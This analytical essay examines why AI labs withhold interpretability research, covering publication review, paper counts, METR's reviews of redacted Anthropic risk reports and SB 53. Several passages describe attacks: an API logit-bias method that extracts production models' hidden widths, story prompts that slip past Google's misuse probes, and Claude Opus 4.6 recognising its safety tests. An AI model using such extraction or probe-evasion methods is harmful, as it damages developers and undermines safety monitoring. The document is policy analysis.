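Shah also said that some of what the team knows about testing for chemical and biological weapons is dangerous, and he doubted that all outside testers could protect it as well as Google can. He raised the argument that companies should keep their algorithmic improvements from spreading, but said he was fairly uncertain about it.

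He partly supported Carlini's complaint about hedging, though he sees the habit as a strength. He said Google is "very paranoid" about commitments and anything else it says it is doing, so he finds its public statements easier to trust than other companies'. He didn't describe how DeepMind approves a paper, and Wiblin didn't ask.

### Publishing constraints at OpenAI

The most useful named source on OpenAI's publication review is Miles Brundage, who helped write several versions of the company's policies on it. In October 2024 he announced in *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next* that he was resigning after more than six years, most recently as an adviser on whether OpenAI and the world were ready for artificial general intelligence. He wrote that OpenAI was now so prominent, and its output "reviewed from so many different angles", that he found it hard to publish on all the topics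 he cared about. He had not always agreed with the company about publication review, but he thought some constraints were reasonable in industry.

Fortune (2024) reported this as OpenAI placing "increasingly restrictive limits" on what he could say in published research, which is a stronger charge than he made. He said the constraints had "become too much" for him, but he also cited wanting to be less biased and having finished much of what he had set out to do. He couldn't say which reason mattered most, and he recommended OpenAI as a place to work.

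Brundage worked on policy, where readers can easily take an employee's paper for the company's position on a law. He thought that policy research, more often than safety and security work, is better done outside a company. His experience is therefore weak evidence of whether OpenAI restricts papers on sparse autoencoders.

The later complaints come from OpenAI's economists. In December 2025, four people told WIRED that the company had become more guarded about publishing research on the harm AI might do to the economy, according to an extract in beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*. They said this had contributed to at least two departures, including that of Tom Cunningham, who left in September after concluding that it had become difficult to publish high-quality research. In a parting message to colleagues, he described a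 growing tension between rigorous analysis and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm" for the company. CleanTechnica (2025) quotes OpenAI as responding that it had only expanded the scope of the economic research team.

Claims in accounts like this tend to get stronger as other outlets repeat them. Futurism's *Closed Book* changed Cunningham's "advocacy arm" to "propaganda arm", and turned the tension he described into a flat statement that the team was veering away from real research. Cunningham declined to comment to WIRED. Readers have reason to be similarly cautious about the Financial Times report on DeepMind, which most people know through summaries.

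In April 2026, the New York Times added more specific claims. Kyle Saunders, in *AI Politics 13*, describes the article, in which anonymous sources said that OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, had killed or sidelined five kinds of study:

- the environmental effects of AI
- differences between men and women in using ChatGPT
- differences between cities and the countryside in using it
- how ChatGPT influences people's choice of career
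- long-run economic forecasts

The sources described the company as unwilling to release research about a problem until it had a solution. Lehane told the newspaper, on the record, "We want to do applied physics, not theoretical physics." He didn't deny that OpenAI had given some research lower priority, but presented this as a preference for practical work.

OpenAI still publishes economics research. In the same month, its economists released a study that found 18% of US jobs at relatively higher risk of being eliminated in the near term, according to Morningstar. Within that group, they expected reorganisation or growth more often than outright losses. This is only weak evidence against a ban on uncomfortable subjects, because the economists were disputing gloomier forecasts, which suited the company.

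A rule against publishing problems without solutions would badly damage interpretability research, which often finds that a model is doing something worrying before anyone knows how to stop it. OpenAI doesn't seem to apply such a rule to safety research, at least not consistently. In September 2026 its chief scientist wrote publicly that the company could rely less and less on reading its models' reasoning, although the monitors meant to help were still in development. OpenAI's interpretability researchers seem to have said nothing in public about how the company reviews their papers. The closest thing is a colleague's remark that much safety research was too short or informal for the company's main blog, which is a complaint about the lack of an outlet, not about reviewers.

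### Anthropic's case-by-case review

Little is public about how Anthropic reviews papers. The best first-hand description is a short reply that a staff member gave in 2023 to a reader of the company's *Core views* essay, who had asked how Anthropic decided what to publish. The staff member said that no area of research is automatically safe to publish, and that Anthropic weighs each release's expected benefit to safety against the risk of speeding up AI capabilities. Difficult cases go to a formal review for information hazards, meaning knowledge that could do harm if it spread.

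According to the reply, an interpretability paper has to pass the same test as any other, which corrects the impression the essay can easily give that Anthropic holds back only capabilities research and publishes everything else. The staff member did not mention competition as a factor, and declined to explain in detail what Anthropic regards as safe to publish, saying that would itself be irresponsible. That may well be right, since people would learn what to look for from a list of findings too dangerous to publish, but without those details outsiders can't check whether Anthropic applies the test as described. The company doesn't appear to have said who carries out the review, how long it takes or how often it stops a paper.

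Anthropic publishes some findings that make its product look bad. Saunders contrasts OpenAI's reported treatment of its economists with two Anthropic studies. One found that some people had let Claude make very personal decisions for them and later regretted it. In the other, junior engineers who used Claude's coding tool finished their tasks only slightly faster and understood the work less well. He adds that Anthropic has built its brand partly by publishing unfavorable results, so its willingness to publish them may itself be good business. Anthropic's reviewers evidently let some embarrassing results through, but outsiders don't know about any they blocked.

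The same reader had asked whether Anthropic should keep more of its interpretability research private, and gave an example. Stanford researchers had just published Hyena, a design meant to rival the transformer by handling much longer texts with far less computation. They cited several results from the Transformer Circuits Thread as reasons for their design choices, and wrote that their work would not have been possible without progress in mechanistic interpretability. Anthropic had published those results to help people understand models, and most of the Thread's papers then were about toy models and very small transformers. A reviewer weighing safety benefits against faster capabilities would have had little reason to block publication.

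## Publication counts and redacted reports

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) counted the safety papers that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published from January 2022 to July 2024. Of the 80 papers, 19 were on mechanistic interpretability. The only larger category was training models with human feedback, with 31.

### The 2024 count

To qualify, a paper had to concern preventing large-scale misuse or accidents, and either appear on a company's website or have a first author who listed the company as an affiliation. The researchers searched the companies' websites by hand and used a program to search a preprint server for titles with certain safety terms. They left out Google Brain's work from before its merger with DeepMind, and put each paper in the one category that fitted it best.

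Anthropic wrote most of the interpretability papers. Delaney and colleagues credited it with 12 out of 17, leaving five for OpenAI and Google DeepMind together. The 17 doesn't match their total of 19 and probably comes from a first version that missed some papers because of a coding error. The publisher's page for IAPS's *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* still gives an older overall total of 61 papers instead of 80. If the correction only added papers, Anthropic wrote between 12 and 14 of the 19, or 63 to 74%.

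Arthur Conmy, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, objected that the count had missed about half of his team's output. In a comment on *IAPS* (Stein-Perlman, 2024), a forum post about the study, he listed three missing papers. One introduced the SAE design that OpenAI had compared with its own method, and another introduced JumpReLU, the SAE design used in Gemma Scope. He also listed two forum posts that he considered comparable to Anthropic's Circuits Updates, which the study had counted, and two papers that would qualify under a broader definition of interpretability. Counting all seven would lower Anthropic's share to between 46 and 54%.

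Delaney replied that the missing papers had none of the search terms in their titles and no link from the company's website. He said that adding them afterwards would have treated the companies inconsistently, and that he preferred to let each company decide what counts as a paper. This rule is clear, but it favours a company that lists informal notes among its papers, as Anthropic does, over one that posts them on a forum. Anthropic probably published the most interpretability research in this period, but by a smaller margin than the count suggests.

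Strauss, Moore and colleagues published a larger count, *Real World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, in April 2025. It covers 9,439 papers on generative AI that five companies and six American universities published between January 2020 and March 2025. It isn't much help for comparing Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind on interpretability, because it mainly compares companies with universities. It also reuses Delaney and colleagues' data for papers on Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites, so it isn't an independent check on the earlier count.

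### What paper counts miss

Stein-Perlman called paper counts crude because they don't account for the papers' quality and sometimes miss valuable research that isn't in a paper. For example, the three SAE releases of 2024 would each count as one paper, although Google DeepMind released more than 400 trained SAEs for Gemma 2 and Anthropic released none for Claude. A short issue of Circuits Updates would count as much as the much longer workspace paper. A study of a production model would also count the same as a study of a one-layer transformer, though outsiders can repeat only the second.

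A more serious problem with using publication counts to compare what companies withhold is that outsiders don't know how much research each company has done. Suppose company A completes 20 interpretability studies and publishes 12, while company B completes five and publishes them all. A looks far more open by publication count, even though it has withheld 40% of its studies and B has withheld none.

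Delaney and colleagues acknowledged that unpublished work might be a significant gap in their data. They thought it mattered less for interpretability, which they called "relatively unproblematic to publish", than for research on defending models against attackers. They also expected impressive interpretability research to help a company recruit, which is a reason to publish it. But they noted that understanding models can help people design better ones, citing Hyena as an example, and warned that sharing such results could put a company at a commercial disadvantage. They had no way to measure which of these incentives was stronger.

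### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, has read both the full and the public versions of some of Anthropic's risk reports, so it could see exactly what the company removed. In these reports, Anthropic assesses whether its models could contribute to a catastrophe. They aren't interpretability papers, so they offer only indirect evidence about how Anthropic treats that research.

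The first such report, in 2025, was about the risk that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 would commit sabotage. Anthropic gave METR both versions of the report and asked it to comment publicly on the redactions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) considers how much Anthropic had removed, whether its stated reasons were good, whether it had fairly weighed those reasons against the public's interest in transparency, and whether the missing text affected any of METR's disagreements with the report.

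METR found the redactions fairly small and, on balance, justified. They covered how Anthropic filters its training data, how it trains its models, how the models differ across generations, and the status of its internal research. Anthropic said, in general terms, that it redacted the text to prevent misuse and to protect commercially sensitive information. METR agreed that the redacted text fell into these two categories, but didn't say which passages fell into which. It thought the details would plausibly benefit competitors and that publishing them would have done little to improve transparency or safety.

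METR did ask for one change. Anthropic had redacted some of its evidence that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than an earlier model, and METR considered this evidence important to the argument. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic said in the public version that it had given METR an estimate of the increase in training compute, but it kept the estimate itself secret.

METR did not name interpretability among the redacted topics, though "internal research efforts" could include it. The redacted training details resemble what Anthropic leaves out of its interpretability papers, such as Claude's size and the exact data used to build a tool. METR's view that these details would help competitors is therefore relevant to Anthropic's papers, although METR was not asked to assess them.

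In March 2026, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* assessed the unredacted report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR's main disagreement was about the alignment tests, which it thought might be less reliable because the model could recognise that it was being tested, and it recommended a deeper investigation. Two months later, Anthropic published its NLA findings on this problem in Opus 4.6. In this case, Anthropic released interpretability evidence relevant to a weakness in its own safety argument.

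A company can also keep evidence from the public without redacting anything. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* covers another Anthropic report from February 2026. Anthropic had no specific redactions it wanted METR to comment on, but the report relied heavily on private evidence, including internal tests and a survey of how staff used Anthropic's models, and gave only a summary of the survey results. METR (2026) didn't assess whether Anthropic should have published more, but judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the survey's sample was too small and its questions were not detailed enough.

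How much METR can tell the public about redactions depends on its agreement with the company. The terms were loose in the multi-company pilot project behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. They were different for *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) and for the assessment METR published in November 2026.

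| METR publication | What the company could do | What METR told readers about redactions |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report, early 2026 | Redact or anonymise its private information, or leave the project without any announcement | Only those METR considered highly relevant to its conclusions on risk |
| Review by Jurkovic and colleagues, October 2026 | Redact any part of the review, or veto it | Anthropic made none |
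| Assessment of research acceleration, November 2026 | Redact any non-public information | Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative |

In the pilot, METR agreed to remove some interesting supporting details without marking where they had been, so readers can't assume that passages with no marked redactions are complete. The statement by Jurkovic and colleagues is much clearer, but it applies only to their review. Anthropic still redacted the public version of the risk report they reviewed.

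### The November 2026 assessment

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic said it couldn't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of the information could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power or training, was commercially sensitive.

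METR used its new access to study how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to Anthropic, the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". (Whether that is a hazard reason or a commercial one is a separate question.)

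METR included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, but some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the information Anthropic wanted removed. It also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Another expert might have reached a different conclusion from the same evidence, so readers have to rely on METR's judgement as well as its honesty.

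METR had also read the private version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, which included an important caveat missing from the public version. In the public version, Anthropic reported that AI had sped up its research by a large amount, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version was less certain. Anthropic's central estimate there was just under 2, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private figures.

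The public sentence may well have been accurate, but it sounded more definite than what Anthropic had written privately. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. The missing caveat seems unlikely to have helped a competitor train a better model. A company could do the same with an interpretability finding by publishing a percentage and leaving out its doubts about it, and readers without access to the full text wouldn't know.

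On 27 November, Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, asked Anthropic for the unredacted METR report. Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December. White (2026) wrote that the missing information was "highly commercially sensitive" and could speed up other developers' work. She accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify, and called this a trade-off that Anthropic continued to assess.

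Byrne (2026) replied the same day that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were "prioritising competition with their peers over public safety", and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He argued that a good reason for not publishing information isn't necessarily a good reason for withholding it from a parliamentary committee. Anthropic had already shared the information with METR, so it evidently doesn't object to every confidential disclosure, though it might reasonably worry more about leaks as more people see it.

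The dispute is over redacted evidence about the speed of Anthropic's research as a whole, not about interpretability. The company's explanation for the redaction would apply to an interpretability result only if that result helped people build more capable models.

### Reviews of OpenAI and Google DeepMind

METR lists five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026. The closest equivalents for OpenAI are a summary of the advice METR gave on safety experiments for gpt-oss, with OpenAI's responses, and a three-week test of the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. These covered OpenAI's methods and security, and neither compared full and public reports. METR lists no review of a Google DeepMind risk report, although it says it has piloted risk assessments with the company, among others.

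Almost all of this evidence about redaction concerns Anthropic, which has repeatedly let an outsider see what it removes. No outsider has published a similar comparison for OpenAI or Google DeepMind, which may withhold as much or more.

### Redaction under California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to summarise their assessments of those risks when they release a new frontier model. A developer may redact these documents to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws.

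The developer must then describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without defeating the purpose of the redaction. It must also keep the unredacted information for five years. The law lists trade secrets and public safety separately, so a company that follows it closely would have to be clearer than Templeton and colleagues, who cited "both safety and competitive reasons" for withholding details of Claude 3 Sonnet. But a company may still give both reasons for the same passage, and the law doesn't require an independent reviewer to check them.

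Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, has a section on the scope of its redactions. SB 53 may not be the reason for that section, since Anthropic was already marking and explaining redactions in October 2025, before the law took effect. The law applies to documents that developers publish to comply with it, so it doesn't cover the redactions to the November assessment, which METR wrote. Readers know about those redactions because METR had secured the right to disclose them.

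SB 53 doesn't require companies to publish interpretability research, or to explain what they leave out of a paper. A company would have to explain a missing interpretability detail only if it redacted the detail from one of the documents the law requires. Suppose a draft of such a document contains the sentence "A probe at layer 40 flagged 3% of the test transcripts." The company has to give a reason, such as protecting a trade secret, if it blacks out the layer number, but not if it wrote the sentence without the number in the first place.

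## Hazard or commercial confidentiality: which explains the withholding?

A company that redacts a layer number could be protecting a trade secret, taking a safety precaution or both, and the reason it gives is weak evidence of which. It is more informative to compare what the three companies have done with what a company would do if it had only one of these motives.

If hazard is the reason, companies should withhold more when the information is more dangerous. They should be just as careful with open-weight models, and most careful where outsiders can use the information. If commercial confidentiality is the reason, they should withhold information linked to production models, even when nobody can describe a plausible harm. If the work of publishing is the reason, they should leave out only what takes a lot of work to release.

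| Item | If hazard is the reason | If confidentiality is the reason | If cost is the reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Withhold the most capable models, release weak ones | Withhold anything the company sells | Release, except where old files need work |
| Trained SAEs | Withhold where outsiders can steer the model | Withhold for production models | Withhold where files are huge or depend on internal code |
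| Residual width | Publish | Withhold for production models | Publish |
| Training data | Withhold the dangerous parts | Withhold anything resembling a product's data | Withhold where rights are hard to clear |
| Deployed probes | Withhold what helps attackers | Withhold what describes the model | Publish what is already written up |
| Unflattering results | Publish, unless they help attackers | Withhold if they concern the company's product | Publish what is already written up |

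A company can have several reasons for withholding research, so it is most useful to define the main reason as the one whose absence would be most likely to change the company's decision. Nobody outside the companies can observe that directly, so any percentage is a rough judgement.

### Residual width

The residual width is the easiest item to judge, because it is a single number that takes no effort to publish and knowing it gives almost nobody a new way to do harm.

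Releasing an SAE reveals the model's width, because the SAE's decoder has one column per feature and the length of each column equals the width. Suppose a company releases an SAE with 100,000 features for a model whose width is secret, and the decoder contains 614,400,000 numbers. Dividing that total by the number of features gives a width of 6,144. A standard transformer has roughly $12n^2$ parameters per layer, where $n$ is the width, or about 453 million here. An outsider who guesses that the model has between 60 and 100 layers would estimate its size at 27 to 45 billion parameters. This estimate can be far off for models that divide their layers into many "experts" and use only a few for each token. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b have the same width despite their different sizes.

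Outsiders have also found widths without an SAE. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, did it using only the API that OpenAI sells to customers. (Most of them, including Carlini, then worked at Google DeepMind, and one worked at OpenAI.)

Their attack uses the last step of a language model, which turns the final activations $g$ into a score for every token in the vocabulary:

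$$z = Ug$$

The list of scores $z$ has about 100,000 numbers for GPT-4, but every possible $z$ is a combination of the columns of $U$, and $U$ has only as many columns as the model's width. In a made-up model with a width of 2 and a vocabulary of four tokens, suppose two prompts produce the scores (1, 1, 2, 1) and (2, 0, 2, 4), and a third produces their sum, (3, 1, 4, 5). The scores from any further prompt will also be a combination of the first two lists, so an outsider can infer that the width is 2. To measure a real model's width, the researchers sent it more prompts than its largest plausible width and counted how many of the resulting lists were independent. On an open model with a width of 2,048, they counted 2,047.

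OpenAI's API returned probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, but it let customers add a bonus to any token's score. The researchers used the bonus to push four new tokens at a time into the top five, subtracted it afterwards, and repeated this until they had enough scores.

Finding the width cost about $1 for OpenAI's ada model (1,024) and $2 for babbage (2,048). It cost $200 and $800 for two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, and OpenAI confirmed that the widths were exactly right. The researchers agreed to OpenAI's request not to publish the GPT-3.5 Turbo widths. They published those of ada, babbage and a third model, reasoning that OpenAI had withdrawn these models, "so disclosing the size is not harmful".

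It isn't obvious whom the GPT-3.5 Turbo widths would have harmed. Carlini and colleagues mention the usual safety argument for such secrecy, that a model is easier to attack when the attacker knows more about it. But they also write that there seem to be "no immediate practical consequences" of learning the model's whole last layer, which reveals much more than the width. The 7-billion-parameter version of the open model Llama has a width of 4,096 and the 65-billion-parameter version has 8,192, so a competitor could have used GPT-3.5 Turbo's width to get a rough idea of how much it cost OpenAI to run.

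The secrecy didn't achieve much either way. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta independently discovered the same weakness and published an estimate of GPT-3.5 Turbo's embedding size, about 4,096, in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024). Their method cost less than $1,000.

Commercial confidentiality is very likely (90%) the main reason for withholding widths. The width is public for Gemma and gpt-oss but secret for GPT-4, Claude and Gemini, as you would expect if confidentiality were the reason, and cost can't explain it. The main reason for doubt is that companies may see the width as a first step towards stealing more of a model. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend their attack beyond one layer, though they invited others to look for one.

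### Trained SAEs

An SAE is most dangerous when its user can alter the model's activations. Templeton and colleagues made Claude write a scam email by turning up one feature, but nobody outside Anthropic could do that to Claude, even if they had the SAE. Anyone can try something similar on Gemma, using the SAEs that Google DeepMind released. If hazard were the main reason for withholding SAEs, companies should be more willing to release them for closed models than for open-weight ones, but the 2024 releases show the opposite.

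One reply is that Gemma's SAEs add little danger because people with its weights can already retrain it to misbehave, whereas Claude is more capable and its weights might leak one day. That's fair, but if Claude's weights leaked, the leak would be far more dangerous than anything an SAE added to it.

Protecting the width can't be the whole explanation for withholding SAEs, because a company could disguise it. As a defence against their own attack, Carlini and colleagues suggest adding extra random dimensions to a model's last step, and they show how this could make GPT-2 small look 1,024 wide instead of 768. A company could lengthen every column of an SAE with small random numbers in the same way. Outsiders have no activations to check the columns against, so they would learn only that the real width is no larger than the apparent one. (Publishing the angles between features instead of the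 features themselves wouldn't work. A large, precise table of angles would reveal the width through the same counting of independent lists.)

No company seems to have tried this, probably because outsiders have so little use for an SAE for a closed model. Low demand is therefore a serious alternative to confidentiality as an explanation, since a company may see no reason to spend staff time releasing files that hardly anyone can use. Confidentiality is still more likely to be the main reason (65%), because companies also withhold an SAE's width, which would take no time to publish. Low demand and staff time together are at about 25%, and hazard is at 10%.

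### Model weights

Hazard and commercial confidentiality are both reasons for a company to keep the weights of its most capable production models private. Giving the weights away would destroy much of the business, and nobody could recall them if people used them to cause harm. Either reason would probably be enough on its own (75%), so the decision is weak evidence of which one matters more.

Old models are a better test of whether hazard or confidentiality explains the withholding. OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss in 2025, so it evidently considered that model safe enough. GPT-3 dates from 2020 and is much less capable, yet OpenAI doesn't seem to have released its weights. Hazard is a poor explanation for that. Confidentiality is only a slightly better one, since a rival would learn little from such an old model. The reason may be legal risk or lack of interest.

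OpenAI's treatment of its ada model also suggests that it protects weights by default. Ada was small, weak and about to be discontinued, but Carlini and colleagues still needed permission to extract its last layer, and they deleted the weights afterwards. This is only modest evidence, because careful security researchers would probably delete such data anyway.

### Training data

OpenAI and Google DeepMind withheld details of their training data even for models whose weights they published. OpenAI kept the gpt-oss data private, and Google DeepMind described Gemma's only in general terms. Confidentiality therefore isn't limited to production models.

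The hazard explanation predicts equal treatment of open and closed models, but it doesn't explain why a company would withhold all its training data. Most training text is harmless, and a company worried about instructions for making weapons, for example, could remove those passages and publish the rest. Publishing training data is feasible, since Olmo's developers do it.

The most likely explanation (75%) is commercial, defined broadly to include the risk of lawsuits. A company may use much the same text and filtering methods for its open models and its products, and copyright holders could search any published data for their work. Cost is the next most likely explanation, at about 20%, because a company can't redistribute licensed text without the owners' agreement. Hazard is the least likely, at about 5%.

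### Details of deployed probes

Google's misuse probes are the best case for the hazard explanation. Details of a filter can help attackers get past it, and the resulting cyberattacks would mostly harm people with no connection to Google. But Google DeepMind withheld several things from its paper on these probes, and the hazard argument is much stronger for some than for others.

The hazard explanation is strongest for the prompts that turned attack requests into stories. The selected probe missed 42% of the disguised attacks, so anyone who had the prompts could use them on Gemini immediately. Hazard is very likely (85%) the main reason for withholding them.

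A copy of the trained probe would be of limited use to an attacker, because its input is Gemini's activations, which only Google can record. The published design is already enough for an attacker to train a similar probe on Gemma, find wording that fools it and hope that the same wording fools Google's. Releasing the trained probe would also reveal Gemini's width, since the probe needs weights for every number in the activation. Hazard and confidentiality are about equally likely explanations for withholding it.

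Knowing the exact layer and the width would hardly help someone disguise a request, and Google publishes both for Gemma. Confidentiality is the more likely reason for leaving them out (85%).

Comparing open and closed models doesn't show whether hazard or commercial confidentiality explains why labs withhold details of defences like these. Anyone who downloads Gemma can run it without a probe, so there is no filter to protect by keeping the probe secret. Under either explanation, only production models would have secret probes.

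Carlini and colleagues followed responsible disclosure by telling the affected companies about their attack and waiting while OpenAI and Google changed their APIs. They then published the method, arguing that malicious people would probably find it anyway. Google can't fix its probes as completely, because there will always be new ways to disguise a request, so it has a better reason than most to keep some details secret indefinitely.

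### Unflattering results

All three companies have published some results that make their own products look bad. For example, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 often seemed to recognise its safety tests without mentioning it, and Google DeepMind traced several of Gemini's faults to its training. A company protecting its reputation would hide such results, whereas hazard is a reason to hide them only if they also help attackers.

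This is weaker evidence of openness than it looks, because the companies may have published only the mildest of their embarrassing results. Scientists at Google DeepMind told the Financial Times that the company was reluctant to publish work that made Gemini look worse than its rivals, though nobody has said publicly that this work included interpretability research.

It's fairly likely (70%) that at least one of the three companies has softened, delayed or dropped an interpretability result mainly to protect its reputation. This is a modest claim, since a single case would make it true and these are large companies that have done this research for years. There is no good basis for estimating how often it happens.

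### Findings that help people build better models

Interpretability findings could also be hazardous less directly, by helping people build better models. If fast AI progress is dangerous, a paper could do harm even if nothing in it looks dangerous.

The standard example is the induction head, which Anthropic researchers described in 2021 and 2022. This part of a transformer continues a pattern by finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and copying what came next. Suppose a story mentions someone called Okafor, and the model splits the name into "Ok" and "afor". When "Ok" appears again, an induction head finds the earlier "Ok" and makes "afor" more likely. Induction heads may account for much of a model's ability to learn from examples in its prompt.

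Other researchers turned this finding into a test for new architectures. In *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (2022), they trained tiny two-layer models to remember which token had followed a special marker, and to look up the value paired with a given key. Each task had only 5,000 training examples, so researchers could reject a bad design quickly, without the expense of training a full language model.

*Hyena Hierarchy* (Poli, Massaroli and colleagues, 2023) used similar tasks, "grounded in recent work on mechanistic interpretability", to work out which properties of attention an alternative should keep. For example, attention can connect any two points in a text, and it doesn't need more parameters for longer texts. But the computation it requires grows with the square of the text's length $L$, whereas Hyena's grows as $L \log L$. Going from 1,000 tokens to 64,000 multiplies attention's computation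 by 4,096 and Hyena's by about 100. In the paper's tests, Hyena ran twice as fast as highly optimised attention at about 8,000 tokens and 100 times as fast at 64,000. A Hyena model with 335 million parameters needed 20% less training computation to predict text as well as a transformer.

By late 2023 this approach had a name, "mechanistic design", which *Zoology* (2023) defines as using what interpretability researchers have learned about models to design new architectures and learning algorithms.

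It's less clear how much difference the interpretability research made. *Zoology* also traces the recall task back to work on memory in the late 1960s, and notes that by 2014 researchers were testing neural networks with artificial versions of it. So Hyena's designers might have come up with similar tests without Anthropic's work.

One commenter on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a LessWrong post about the *Hungry Hungry Hippos* paper, doubted that designs like these mattered, and knew of no advance inspired by interpretability that had contributed to a state-of-the-art model. Another replied that interpretability had led to just as few improvements in alignment. In favour of caution, the first commenter also said that because so few advances last, a long run of harmless papers is little reassurance about the next one, and a single important advance could have a very large effect.

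Those doubts look weaker now. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, wrote that the discovery of induction heads led to better state space models, such as *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, which process long texts with less computation than attention needs. Alternatives to ordinary attention have also reached some of the largest models. Zhang, You and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi Linear*, reported that combining ordinary attention with Kimi Delta Attention, which needs less computation, outperformed ordinary attention alone in fair comparisons. Kimi (2026) used Kimi Delta Attention in Kimi K3, an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters. This doesn't show that induction heads influenced K3, and Zhang and colleagues don't mention them in their abstract. But it is no longer safe to assume that ideas of this kind never work at scale.

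The risk of speeding up progress is real, but it explains few of the gaps that outsiders can see. Findings and methods carry most of that risk, and the companies publish a lot of both. They withhold things like residual widths and trained SAEs, which would contribute much less to a new architecture. This risk is unlikely to be the main reason for withholding any of the six items in the table (under 10% for each). It may have led a company to keep a whole finding private, since Anthropic says it weighs this risk when it reviews papers. The odds that one of the three has done so seem about even, and outsiders would probably not know.

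### Withholding for a named hazard

Anthropic and OpenAI clearly withheld details of their recent cryptography research because of hazard. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government and restricted access to the findings, and they said they were not publishing their methods or the exact dates of their discoveries.

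Anthropic had been much more open about cryptography in July. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* describes an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and another on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither affected any system in use. Within five months, Anthropic had published these attacks and withheld others that might be dangerous, as the hazard explanation predicts. In interpretability, the clearest difference between published and withheld work is whether the model is a product, as the contrast between Gemma and Gemini shows.

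The December statement also implies that the findings will become less dangerous to publish as people switch to the newer "post-quantum" standards, which the weaknesses don't affect. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems to them in the first half of 2027. By contrast, the widths of ada and babbage became publishable because OpenAI had stopped selling the models.

The statement partly serves the companies' own interests, because it advertises how capable their unreleased models are. The companies also consulted the government closely on what to disclose, so the decision wasn't entirely theirs. But commercial rivalry is a poor explanation for why two competitors announced the same policy together.

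None of the companies has explained a gap in its interpretability research this precisely. Their vaguer safety reasons may still be sincere, since a detailed explanation can itself reveal sensitive information. However, Anthropic and OpenAI described what was at risk without saying which ciphers were weak or how to break them. Anthropic could presumably do the same for an SAE if it thought the SAE was dangerous.

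### Information that would accelerate rivals

The hardest reason to classify is that publication would speed up other developers, which Anthropic gave as a reason for its redactions to METR's November assessment. Speeding up other developers could be dangerous and could also help rivals catch up, so the same disclosure could raise both hazard and commercial concerns.

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was a stronger reason for secrecy than safety. A month later, in Stanford eCorner's *Open-Source vs. Closed-Source AI* (2023), he predicted that safety would one day be the "obvious and immediate driver". If he was right, outsiders might not notice the change in motive, because OpenAI would be withholding the same kinds of information before and after it.

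Whether a company uses the information it withholds would be better evidence of its motive. Suppose interpretability researchers find a way to halve the cost of training a model. If the company's leaders think faster progress is dangerous no matter who makes it, they should hesitate to use the method themselves. If they keep it secret and use it in their very next model, either they are protecting an advantage or they believe progress is safer when their own company makes it.

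A company that believes its lead makes AI safer will see protecting that lead as a safety measure, so almost everything it does will fit both safety and commercial motives. Only decisions that sacrifice money or competitive position can help distinguish the two. Anthropic's choice not to release the first Claude in 2022 is one example, but that was four years ago and there are few others.

If every serious competitor already knows a method, withholding it no longer protects the company's lead over them, but could still keep it from more reckless developers. A company that continued to withhold it would look more concerned about hazard. If a company licensed a supposedly dangerous method to its rivals for a fee, that would suggest that danger had never been its main concern.

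Anthropic would probably have made most of the November redactions for commercial reasons alone (80% likelihood), since it called the missing information "highly commercially sensitive" when refusing to give it to a parliamentary committee. The likelihood that it would have made them for safety reasons alone is close to 50%. An outside reviewer who had read the full text could make these estimates much more precise by counting how many of the redacted passages would help only a competitor, only someone trying to cause harm, or both.
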